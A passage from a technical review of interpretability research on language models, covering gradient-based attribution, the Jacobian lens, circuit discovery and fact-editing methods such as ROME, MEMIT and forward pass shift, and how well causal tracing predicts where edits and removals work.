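With $v'=0$, the slope in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5 and gives the right answer, $5\cdot 0.5=2.5$. But a program can only sample the path. With five samples, at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the slope is 1 at only the first two, so the program returns 2 instead of 2.5.

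Attribution patching uses a second prompt in place of the zero. Ordinary activation patching runs the model on prompt $x$, inserts the value that $v$ takes on another prompt $x'$, and measures how $m$ changes. Attribution patching estimates that change from the slope:

$$\Delta m \approx \big(v(x')-v(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\Big|_{x} .$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every component. The estimate is reliable only if $m$ is close to linear between the two values, and attention often breaks this condition. Suppose a head gives 1% of its attention to the position that holds the answer, and patching would raise that position's raw score by 8. The attention weight would rise from 0.01 to about 0.97, but the slope at the start is $0.01\cdot 0.99$, so the linear estimate is an increase of 0.08. If the head starts with half its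 attention there, the same patch raises the weight by 0.5, but the estimate is an increase of 2, even though the weight can't exceed 1. The method can therefore miss important components and exaggerate the effects of others.

The choice of $m$ matters for the same reason. The derivative of a token's probability $p$ with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The derivative of a difference between two scores doesn't shrink like this, so the difference is usually the better quantity to differentiate.

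### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to look for the units behind individual facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. To score a unit, they took a sentence with the answer left out, scaled the unit's activation from zero to its real value, and integrated the derivative of the right answer's probability along the way. Because a unit can score well on one sentence by responding to its wording, they repeated the procedure with several phrasings of the same fact and kept the units that scored highly on most of them, which they called knowledge neurons.

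The name promises more than the calculation delivers. The integral of a derivative is the difference between the values at the two ends, so for a single unit

$$\mathrm{IG}(v) = p(v) - p(0),$$

which is exactly what switching the unit off would cost the answer. The score therefore describes how much recall depends on the unit, not whether the unit stores the fact.

For one unit on its own, integration would even be slower than switching the unit off. It saves time only when a program scales many units together and reads all their derivatives from the same backward passes, and then the equality holds for the sum of the scores but not for each score. This can be an advantage. Suppose two units back each other up, with $m=\min(a+b,\,1)$ and $a=b=1$:

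| Method | Credit for $a$ | Credit for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 |
| Switching off one unit at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, one unit at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, both units together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Switching off both units would remove all of $m$, but only the last method gives either of them any credit. Single-component patching can miss backups, as the Hydra effect shows, so agreement with it is an imperfect test of a gradient method. Splitting the credit evenly between the two units is also partly a convention, since no experiment on one unit alone would produce 0.5.

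### Ranking attention heads

Reversed attention is a matrix that shows which attention scores training would raise or lower. Katz and Wolf tested whether it also shows which heads the model currently uses. They ranked the heads by the average size of this matrix over a set of training examples. Then they switched off every head and turned them back on in order of rank, measuring accuracy as they went. The score is the area under the accuracy curve, so a ranking does well if the first few heads are enough to restore the right answers.

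For comparison, they ranked the heads by causal mediation, which patches the output of one head at a time and measures the effect on the prediction. They also tried a random order and a ranking by the size of the ordinary attention matrices. The 21 tasks included prompts in plain English and lists of solved examples from which the model has to infer the task. These are their results for six tasks of the second kind in GPT-2 XL:

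| Task | Random, 1 example | Causal mediation, 1 example | Reversed attention, 1 example | Random, 5 examples | Causal mediation, 5 examples | Reversed attention, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| First word in the alphabet | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Middle of three words | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
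| Capital of a country | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Next item in a series | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

With five examples, reversed attention did best on all six tasks, though its lead on capitals (0.42 to 0.40) is too small to mean much. With one example, causal mediation did best on four of the six. Ordinary attention did worse than a random order on every task with five examples, which is good evidence that a head can have large attention weights without mattering for the answer.

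Katz and Wolf observe that reversed attention does well when the model can already do the task. This makes sense because the matrix is a derivative of the loss. Given one example antonym pair, GPT-2 XL gets only 18% of the antonyms right, so the derivative mostly shows what training would have to change to produce the right word. With five examples, it gets 53% right, and the derivative is more likely to point to heads that already contribute to the answer. A method that differentiates the loss therefore reflects both learning and recall, in proportions that depend on how well the model can already do the task.

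Averaging also gives the most weight in the ranking to examples on which the model is unsure or wrong, because the gradients nearly vanish on answers it is sure of.

The test shows that the top heads do much to restore the answer when all other heads are switched off, but it doesn't show that the intact model depends on them. The scores also can't be compared across tasks, because the full model's accuracy varies.

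Reversed attention takes roughly 1/400 of the compute that causal mediation does on GPT-2 XL. Causal mediation needs a forward pass for each of the model's 1,200 heads on every example. Reversed attention needs one forward and one backward pass, and a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Katz and Wolf acknowledge that other gradient methods might do as well or better.

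### Attention patching

If reversed attention describes how the model should have attended, adding it to the forward pass should improve the model's answers without changing its weights. Katz and Wolf call this attention patching. They compute the reversed attention matrix for each training example, average it for each head, and add the average, scaled by a learning rate, to the head's attention on new prompts. Negative entries mark attention that training would raise, so the scaling has to reverse the sign. The matrix's rows sum to zero, so each row of the head's attention still sums to one, although individual attention weights can become negative.

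With no solved examples in the prompt, patching raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to 94% at capitalising words and from 46% to 100% at picking the middle of three words. With one solved example, patching raised accuracy on antonyms from 18% to 56%. Adding averages of ordinary attention instead gave 43% accuracy on antonyms and 0% on capitalisation, and lowered accuracy at picking the middle word.

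These interventions change the forward pass itself, so they support the claim that the matrices contain something the model can use. But every prompt must have the same length and format, because the method adds the same pattern to the same positions. Such a fixed pattern is nearly enough to solve "pick the middle word", where the answer is always in the same place. On antonyms with no solved examples, where the answer isn't in the prompt, accuracy reached only 8%. Katz and Wolf present the experiment as a check on reversed attention and say that ordinary gradient descent changes the model more effectively.

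### Circuits of single units

Gradient methods become much more useful when there are hundreds of thousands of components to search. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used them to find circuits among the individual MLP units of Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit is a small set of components that carries out a behaviour. Many researchers had thought MLP units were too entangled for finding circuits, so they instead trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express activations as combinations of more interpretable features.

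The test concerned grammar. The model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", and a paired prompt, "The parent", reverses the answer. Arora and colleagues scored every unit on 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit $C$, and tested it on 40 new pairs. They replaced the activations of all units outside the circuit, or all units inside it, by their averages over a dataset. With $m(\varnothing)$ for the result when every unit has its average value,

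$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{only } C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{intact})-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\text{without } C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{intact})-m(\varnothing)} .$$

The ideal values are 1 and 0. "Faithfulness" here measures whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, a narrower meaning than in Jacovi and Goldberg's work.

Arora and colleagues made two choices that kept the circuits small. They scored the activations inside the MLP layer instead of the vector the layer writes to the residual stream, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes in their setup, with RelP, a method that takes one.

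RelP changes only the backward pass. During differentiation it treats attention weights, the scaling factors of layer normalisation and part of each nonlinearity as constants. For example, Llama's nonlinearity is $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. At $x=2$ the output is 1.76, but the true derivative is 1.09, so gradient times activation gives 2.18. If $\sigma(2)=0.88$ is held constant, the derivative is 0.88 and the product matches the output of 1.76. RelP also halves the gradient where the gated MLP multiplies two numbers together. If the numbers are 3 and 4, gradient times activation without the halving assigns 12 to each, for a total of 24, twice their product.

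With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all comparisons and was the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a 2025 set of standard tests for methods that find circuits. The results held when Arora and colleagues scored the units without paired prompts.

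This is convincing because the altered backward pass is used only to select candidate units, while the circuit is tested on the original model. If the constants in RelP distorted the scores badly, the circuits would fail those tests. The tests would not reveal every distortion, however. Because RelP treats attention weights as constants, no credit reaches the queries and keys that determine which tokens a head attends to. The attention heads also keep running during the test, so the 200 units are not the whole mechanism of agreement.

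Subject-verb agreement in four sentence templates also differs from factual recall. Arora and colleagues studied a closer case, a prompt that requires going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of units for the intermediate steps, such as city to state, and changed the model's output by steering those units.

### The Jacobian lens

The methods so far assign a number to each component. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) instead uses derivatives to read an internal vector as words. This method, called the Jacobian lens, comes from Anthropic, and most of the paper's experiments use the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

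A Jacobian is the matrix of all derivatives of one vector with respect to another. The lens starts from the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ and asks how a small change there would affect the final vectors at that position and every later position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over both positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JL}_\ell(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{ln}_f(xJ_\ell)\,D\big).$$

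Here $J_\ell$ multiplies a row vector from the right. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, the formula would give the logit lens. The highest-ranked tokens in the resulting list are those that $x$ would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average over many contexts.

Including later positions matters for recall. At "Music", a tuned lens learns to predict "is", but the Jacobian lens can show "Apple" because information about the owner affects what the model writes several words later.

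In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out $3^2-2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of this appeared in the output. In the last few layers, the reading changed to the next piece of "crookedly". The logit lens agrees closely with the Jacobian lens near the end of the network but does worse in earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues still find it useful and say it captures much of the same structure.

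In roughly the first third of the model, the Jacobian lens's readings are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. The basic version of the lens is also limited to single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no direction of its own.

### Can the readings explain what the model does?

Pettyjohn and colleagues class all lenses, including one made of derivatives, as observational tools that don't establish mechanisms by themselves. A derivative describes the effect of an intervention, but the interventions here are infinitesimal and were made on 1,000 other prompts. If "nine" appears in the reading, vectors like this one tend to promote "nine". A test on this prompt is needed to find out whether the model used the nine here.

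Gurnee and colleagues ran such tests by swapping concepts. Each token has a direction at each layer. Their method measures how much of each of two directions a vector contains, swaps the two amounts, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. When they swapped soccer and rugby, the model that had selected soccer as its sport answered "Rugby". They acknowledge that this result is partly true by construction, because the directions come from derivatives of the output.

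In a stricter experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split the average vector for a concept, such as a sport, into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. They gave both parts the same length and repeated the swap with each. Swapping the lens part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also stopped later layers from rebuilding the lens part, the effect of the remainder fell to zero.

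So the lens finds a small part of the vector that has a large effect on what the model reports, but it doesn't necessarily find everything the model uses. In another experiment, the model read a passage that called for an adjective as its next word. When the task was only to continue the passage, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the readings. It appeared only when the question asked for the part of speech. The model must have represented the grammar in both cases, so a word's absence from the readings is weak evidence that the information is missing from the model.

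Averaging also removes whatever is specific to one prompt, which is a drawback when explaining one act of recall. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) instead uses the Jacobian at each individual input. In a network made only of matrices and ReLU functions, without bias terms, multiplying the input by this Jacobian gives exactly the output. For example, if $f(x)=\max(0,2x)$ and $x=3$, the slope is 2 and $3\cdot 2=6$. The paper extends this to models such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 by holding their other nonlinear parts fixed during differentiation. The resulting matrix accounts for the whole output on that prompt, but it is different for every input and doesn't show what would happen if the frozen parts changed.

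A method by Hernandez and colleagues, which Gurnee and colleagues cite as related work, falls between these extremes. It uses Jacobians to build one linear map per relation, such as a map from the vector for "Miles Davis" to the one for "trumpet".

### Two theories of the averaged Jacobian

It is not obvious why an average of derivatives should be informative about a full-sized vector. Each derivative is a matrix that is accurate only for small changes around one point, and the average of many such matrices may resemble none of them.

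Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, answer that the averaged Jacobian approximates the best linear prediction of the model's future final vectors. Let $h$ be the internal vector and $f(h)$ the average of those future vectors. In one dimension, their main result says that if $h$ has a normal distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,\,f(h))}{\mathrm{Var}(h)} ,$$

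and the right-hand side is the slope of the straight line that fits $f$ best. Take $f(h)=h^2$. If $h$ is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, both sides are 2.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that internal vectors in Transformers are far from normally distributed, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If $h$ in the same example instead follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long tail, the average derivative is still 2 but the best slope is 4. Yan and colleagues include such a gap between the average derivative and the best slope in their theory. They measured it in Qwen3-8B and found that it shrinks towards the output, as does the error from fitting a curve with a straight line. They attribute the lens's failure in early layers to both being larger there.

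Another problem is that the proof treats the future vectors as a function of $h$ alone, although they also depend on the vectors at other positions. Suppose the result is $h+c$, where $c$ comes from another position and happens to always equal $h$. The best line for predicting the result from $h$ has slope 2, but the derivative with respect to $h$ is 1, because changing $h$ doesn't change $c$. This difference between what a vector predicts and what it causes is the main argument for using derivatives instead of fitting a lens to the output. If the averaged Jacobian equalled the best prediction, it would lose much of its advantage.

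Ostrow and colleagues instead ask which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length one, they write the length of $vJ_\ell$ as a product of three factors:

$$\lVert vJ_\ell\rVert = a(v)\cdot\rho_\tau(v)\cdot\rho_c(v).$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the response to a small push along $v$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ measures how much the responses at different later positions agree, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ measures how much the responses in different contexts agree. Suppose a push produces the responses $(3,0)$ and $(1,0)$ at two later positions in one context, and $(0,3)$ and $(0,-1)$ in another. Their average size is 2. Averaging over positions within each context gives $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which have an average length of 1.5, so $\rho_\tau=1.5/2=0.75$. Averaging these two vectors gives $(1,\,0.5)$, which has length 1.12, so $\rho_c=1.12/1.5\approx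 0.75$. Together, the two averaging steps reduce the size from 2 to 1.12 because nearly half of the response cancels out.

The lens therefore best detects information whose effect is large and consistent across words and texts. It does not depend on how much of the vector's variance lies along a direction, which is consistent with the small shares of variance that Gurnee and colleagues found. The lens will also tend to miss a fact whose effect depends heavily on the question, which limits its use in studies of recall. For example, "Apple" should matter after "is owned by" but not after "was launched in".

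The theory has been tested only on small models. Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers to predict sequences produced by three hidden processes, and varied one factor at a time. When the processes differed in how long their states persisted, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every run. When they differed in how fast their states rotated, the lens gave the predicted order in every run for one layer and in all but one run for the other. Context coherence was harder to control because the Transformers treated even the most context-dependent process fairly uniformly.

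### Which derivatives to average

Both theories suggest that the lens would work better without some of the derivatives in its average. Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the derivatives. They rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B using only the pairs with the largest derivatives, then counted the combinations of layer and position at which one of the lens's top ten tokens named a known intermediate concept. Over six tasks, this count averaged 18.7 for the original lens, 22.1 with the top 20% of pairs, and 16.5 with only the top 1%.

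Filtering didn't improve the lens on multi-hop questions, which require using one fact to find another and are the task most like recall. The original lens scored 16.6 and the filtered one 16.4. The score can also overstate how well a lens works, because a lens scores higher the more places it shows the concept, whether or not the model represents it there.

In the same experiments, a lens built only from each position's effect on itself scored 17.1, not far below the original, while one built from all the other effects scored 15.0. In this test at least, effects on later positions contributed less than the definition of the lens would suggest. Ostrow and colleagues' formulas start at the next position, so they leave out each position's effect on itself, which seems to matter most here.

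Another refinement, *R-lens*, combines the Jacobian lens with RelP. It uses the same averaging as the Jacobian lens but computes the derivatives with RelP's altered backward pass, according to the description of the released files, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. The developers report far fewer incoherent tokens in early layers and an advantage that grows with model size. Removing the R-lens direction for an intermediate concept also had a greater effect than removing the Jacobian lens direction. If these results hold up, part of the noise in the first third of the network comes from how the Jacobian lens takes derivatives, and early layers contain more readable information than that lens shows.

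The evidence on small models is less encouraging: *J-Lens*, a forum post, reports a failed replication on GPT-2.

### Randomising the model

Any of these methods could produce output that looks sensible but depends little on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that this can happen with saliency maps, which use gradients to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier's decision. When they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, some kinds of map hardly changed and mostly traced the edges in the image. These maps looked like explanations of the classifier's decision but could not have been, because the classifier retained nothing from its training. In a second check, they trained the classifier on shuffled labels and compared the maps again.

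Comparing a ranking of heads with a random order, as Katz and Wolf do, shows that the ranking is better than chance in the trained model, but not how the method behaves when there is nothing to find. The tests of Arora and colleagues' circuits are harder to pass by accident, because a set of units with no special role in subject-verb agreement would not preserve the model's choice between "is" and "are" when all other units are set to their average values.

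The check would be particularly informative for the Jacobian lens. Randomising only the layers between the token vectors and the output matrix would still leave something close to the identity matrix in the averaged Jacobian, because of the residual stream, so the lens could still return words related to the current token. But it should no longer return "nine" and "seven" in the middle of "crookedly", because untrained layers can't do the arithmetic.

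## Editing and removal experiments on where knowledge is stored

If certain weights store a fact, changing them should change the model's answer, and deleting them should make the model lose that fact but keep others. Causal tracing and gradients each identify places in the network that may store a fact, and researchers have tested such places by writing new facts into them and by switching them off.

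### Two maps of GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues' causal tracing and Katz and colleagues' measurements of error vectors both cover GPT-2 XL, which makes them fairly easy to compare.

| | Where recall depends on the network (causal tracing) | Where a training step would write a new answer (length of MLP error vectors) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the subject | Mainly MLP layers, with the strongest effect around layer 15 of 48 | About the first quarter of the layers |
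| Last token of the prompt | Mainly attention, in the upper layers | Between the second quarter and the middle |

The two maps nearly match at the subject. The tracing experiments restored ten MLP layers at a time, so they cannot clearly distinguish a peak around layer 15 from one in the first quarter of the layers. The main difference is in the MLP layers at the last token, which get long error vectors although recall there depends mostly on attention.

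Both results can be right, because tracing measures how much of the old answer an activation restores, while the error vector measures how fast the loss for a new answer would fall if the layer's output changed. An MLP layer at the last token may contribute nothing to the current answer and still be a good place to insert a new answer, because the residual stream carries its output to the end of the network without help from attention.

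The maps also come from different prompts. Meng and colleagues traced only facts that the model completed correctly, while the models in the gradient study got about 84% of the prompts wrong before the edit. Drawing both maps from the same prompts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the difference in prompts.

### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to design ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes the second MLP matrix $W_2$ in one layer and treats the layer's whole activation vector $h$ as the key, instead of having one key per unit.

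Suppose the Space Needle is to be in Rome. ROME takes the activation $h_*$ at the last subject token, "Needle", and searches by gradient descent for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome". It then changes the matrix so that $h_*$ produces $v_*$. In this report's notation, the update that Benz and colleagues give is

$$W_2' = W_2 + \frac{(h_*C^{-1})^\top\,(v_*-h_*W_2)}{h_*C^{-1}h_*^\top},$$

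where $C$ records how the entries of $h$ vary together over a large sample of text. Multiplying the new matrix by $h_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

Like a gradient step on one token, ROME's edit adds a single outer product, but it affects other prompts differently. After a gradient step, another input $h'$ receives a share of the shift that depends on the plain overlap $h_*\cdot h'$. ROME's share depends on $h_*C^{-1}h'^\top$, which gives less weight to directions that are strong in all text. Suppose $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, with $h_*=(3,1)$ and $h'=(3,-1)$. The plain overlap is 8, compared with 10 for $h_*$ with itself, so a gradient step gives the other prompt 80% of the shift. ROME's overlap is $1-1=0$, so its edit doesn't shift the output for the other prompt.

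MEMIT, a later method from the same group, can write many facts at once. When writing a single fact, it differs from ROME only in spreading the update over several layers.

The division in ROME's formula can produce an update that badly damages the model. Earlier work had linked model collapse after a single edit to one-token subjects at the very start of the prompt. Benz and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL with an edit that moved China to Antarctica. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold, and both the denominator and the size of the update were a thousand times outside their usual range. Two edits without that combination, one with "Sri Lanka" at the start and one with "Germany" in the middle, did not cause this damage.

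### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME works well at the layers that tracing identifies on average, but this alone doesn't confirm that the facts are stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing also predicts editing success for individual facts. If it does, editing a layer should work better for the facts that tracing locates in that layer.

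They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers, restoring five MLP layers at a time, and then edited the same layers with ROME. Their main measure of success was

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new})-p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1-p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})},$$

the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. If an edit raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.60, the score is 0.5.

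At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range of 4 to 9 that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

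The ROME result alone is less striking than it looks. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Because nearly every edit at those layers succeeded, there was hardly any variation for the tracing effect to predict, and the high figure for the choice of layer probably reflects little more than the failure of edits at the last layer.

This objection has less force against the further experiments. Hase and colleagues also used MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and varied the task to make it more like causal tracing. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the tasks were these:

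| Task | Subject in the prompt | What the edit does |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Intact | Raises a false answer, such as "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Intact | Raises the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Intact | Lowers "Spain" |
| Fact amplification | Intact | Raises "Spain" |
| Fact forcing | Noisy, as in tracing | Raises "Spain" |

Across these tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. The tracing effect explained at most 3.2 percentage points more, although much of the variance remained. The link between tracing and editing was strongest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where the edit has to do almost the same thing as the restored activation in a tracing experiment. Success at erasing a fact did not depend noticeably on where tracing had found it, even though location should matter most for this task.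 The results were similar with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and scores for paraphrases and neighbouring facts.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have accumulated. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because Transformer layers are not interchangeable and later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

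They still see some value in tracing, since it showed that the last subject token matters, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. They argue that tracing shows which activations carry a fact, which is different from where an intervention would best change the answer. But if an edit works nearly everywhere, its success in the predicted place gives little support to localisation studies that check their results by editing.

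Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, agree about causal tracing but reject the broader claim that better mechanistic understanding may not help to change a model's behaviour. In their view, the understanding behind ROME was incomplete. Meng and colleagues described recall as having an MLP stage and an attention stage, yet ROME changes only MLP weights. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly suggest that layers may be the wrong units because some representations seem to span several of them. Dividing models into better units might restore the link between location and editing, but nobody has shown this for the facts in Hase and colleagues' experiments. Editing five layers at once, to match the five restored in tracing, did not bring the link back.

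### An edit without a backward pass

Katz and colleagues' analysis of gradients suggested a simpler editor. Since a gradient step shifts the layer's output towards the target's embedding $e_t$, they skipped the backward pass and added the embedding directly:

$$W_2' = W_2 + \eta\, h_n^\top e_t .$$

Here $h_n$ is the input to $W_2$ at the last token of the prompt, obtained from a single forward pass. The method is called forward pass shift. Unlike a real gradient step on $W_2$, it leaves out the competing tokens, the errors at all earlier positions, and whatever the layers above would have added to the error.

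The editing method was tested on 1,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL. Success is the percentage of edits after which the model ranks the new answer first. Paraphrase is the same percentage for reworded prompts, and neighbourhood is the accuracy on related prompts whose answers the edit should not change. The unedited model gets only 11.2% of these related prompts right, so an edit should keep neighbourhood accuracy at that level.

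| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 93.6 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 0 | 96.4 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 199.8 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 | 103.4 |
| MEND | 71.4 | 17.6 | 7.7 | 95.0 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 | 137.4 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 11.0 | 93.6 |
| Forward pass shift | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 | 93.7 |

The single outer product does as well as ROME on the edited prompt but much worse on paraphrases. It also eliminates nearly half of the model's few correct answers on neighbouring prompts, while ROME preserves almost all of them. The outer product does little damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text. ROME's average perplexity is higher, but the standard deviation is 786, so a few very damaging edits probably account for most of the increase.

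Katz and colleagues attribute the loss on neighbouring prompts to activation patterns that similar prompts share. The overlap rule predicts this for prompts with similar endings. ROME has two advantages here. Its key comes from the subject, and $C^{-1}$ discounts what the prompts have in common.

The choice of layer bears directly on the two maps. Katz and colleagues picked layer 35 because it gave the best results after a search over layers and learning rates. That layer is well above both the tracing peak at the subject and the region of long error vectors at the last token. An edit can therefore succeed almost every time in a place that neither map would have recommended. (They report using the settings that did best on this benchmark, so the method's scores may be slightly flattering.)

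They present the method as a case study and warn that their results may be confusing "editing" with "output shifting". A high success rate shows only that the model now ranks the desired token first for the prompt. If the edit makes the model predict "Paris" after every sentence with a similar ending, the model has acquired a bias towards that word rather than a new fact about Messi.

### Did the edit change a fact?

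Editing a fact in a model should also change the model's answers to questions that depend on that fact. According to Niu and colleagues, Yao and colleagues tested this by changing Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard and asking which city he had studied in. The answer should change from Dublin to Boston. Editing methods succeeded on about 50% of such questions, compared with about 90% of simple paraphrases.

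Niu and colleagues added two tests. The symmetry test checks whether a model edited to output Rome as the capital of Canada also completes "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". The synonymy test checks whether a model edited to recommend a lawyer for a toothache also recommends one for tooth pain.

ROME failed both tests in their examples. The edited GPT-2 XL still completed the sentence about Rome with "Italy" and still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. They then ran both tests on larger sets of facts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. ROME changed the answers to the edited prompts in 96% to 100% of cases, but it scored much lower on symmetry and synonyms.

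The synonym test is more convincing than the symmetry test. "Rome is the capital of Italy" does not contradict the edited fact, since the edit did not involve Italy. A model might also fail the symmetry test on unedited facts, if its training text stated them mostly in one direction. Showing that edited facts are special would require comparing them with facts learned in ordinary training.

Benz and colleagues compared an edited fact with a natural one by applying the logit lens to GPT-2 XL's residual stream during the forward pass, using the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, the first token related to South Africa to appear in the top ten was "Cape", at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the new answer, "Germany", already ranked first at layer 24. The edited model seems to arrive at its answer differently from the original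 model. However, this is one hand-picked example, and the new answer may show up earlier in the logit lens simply because the edit wrote it in a form close to the output embeddings.

The same case illustrates Hase and colleagues' result on a small scale. Causal tracing pointed to layer 7, but editing layer 7 gave qualitatively similar results to editing layer 17.

### Removing what localisation finds

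Removal is a stricter test than editing because it adds no new answer that could override the old one. If a few units store a fact, switching them off should prevent the model from producing it.

The best-known candidates are the knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues identified using integrated gradients. Niu and colleagues applied the same kind of search to grammar in BERT and found one unit for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". The search adjusts one of its thresholds until two to five units remain, so the small number is partly a product of the method and is not by itself evidence that the information is concentrated. The search also picked the plural unit for every noun paired with "these" or "those" and never for singular pairs, which is more informative than the number of units.

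Setting the plural unit to zero lowered the probability of plural words, including some the search had not used, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't a plural form but often comes before plural nouns. The unit therefore seems to reflect word co-occurrence as well as grammar.

These shifts in probability rarely changed the model's choice. On the main test, the model preferred the right determiner in 100% of sentences before the intervention and 94.8% afterwards. On three related tests, its accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite a finding by Yao and colleagues that editing knowledge neurons produced the desired answer in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

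"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" concludes that MLP weights store "token expression patterns", which it does not count as knowledge. Part of this dispute is about what the word "knowledge" means, which no experiment will settle. The measurements support a narrower claim, that the units selected for a fact influence the model's answer but the model can usually answer without them. They don't show where the rest of the information is. Other units may hold copies, or later layers may compensate. Removing more and more of the top-ranked units, and comparing the effect with that of removing random sets of the same size, would show how widely the information is spread.

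Niu and colleagues also argue that facts and grammar may share a mechanism, because the search gives similar results for both. That inference is weak, because two mechanisms can be in the same layers and involve a similar number of units without having anything else in common.

Facts are a difficult case for removal because a model may have learned them from many texts, whereas a memorised passage is more clearly defined. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) introduces two benchmarks for methods meant to locate such passages in a model. The first, INJ, writes a new piece of information into a small set of weights and checks whether a method can find that set. The second, DEL, switches off the neurons a method has selected and measures how much of a passage memorised in pretraining is lost.

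Each benchmark makes up for a weakness in the other. In INJ, the experimenter knows which weights hold the information because training was restricted to those few weights, but ordinary training has no such restriction. DEL uses passages the model learned naturally, but there is no independent record of where they are stored. A model may also complete a passage it hasn't memorised, such as a list of consecutive numbers, and then there is nothing specific to delete.

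*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) notes that localisation can find neurons that contribute to memorisation, but removing them often affects other memorised sequences too. So a single neuron can contribute to many memorised passages.

### The same facts in attention or in the MLP

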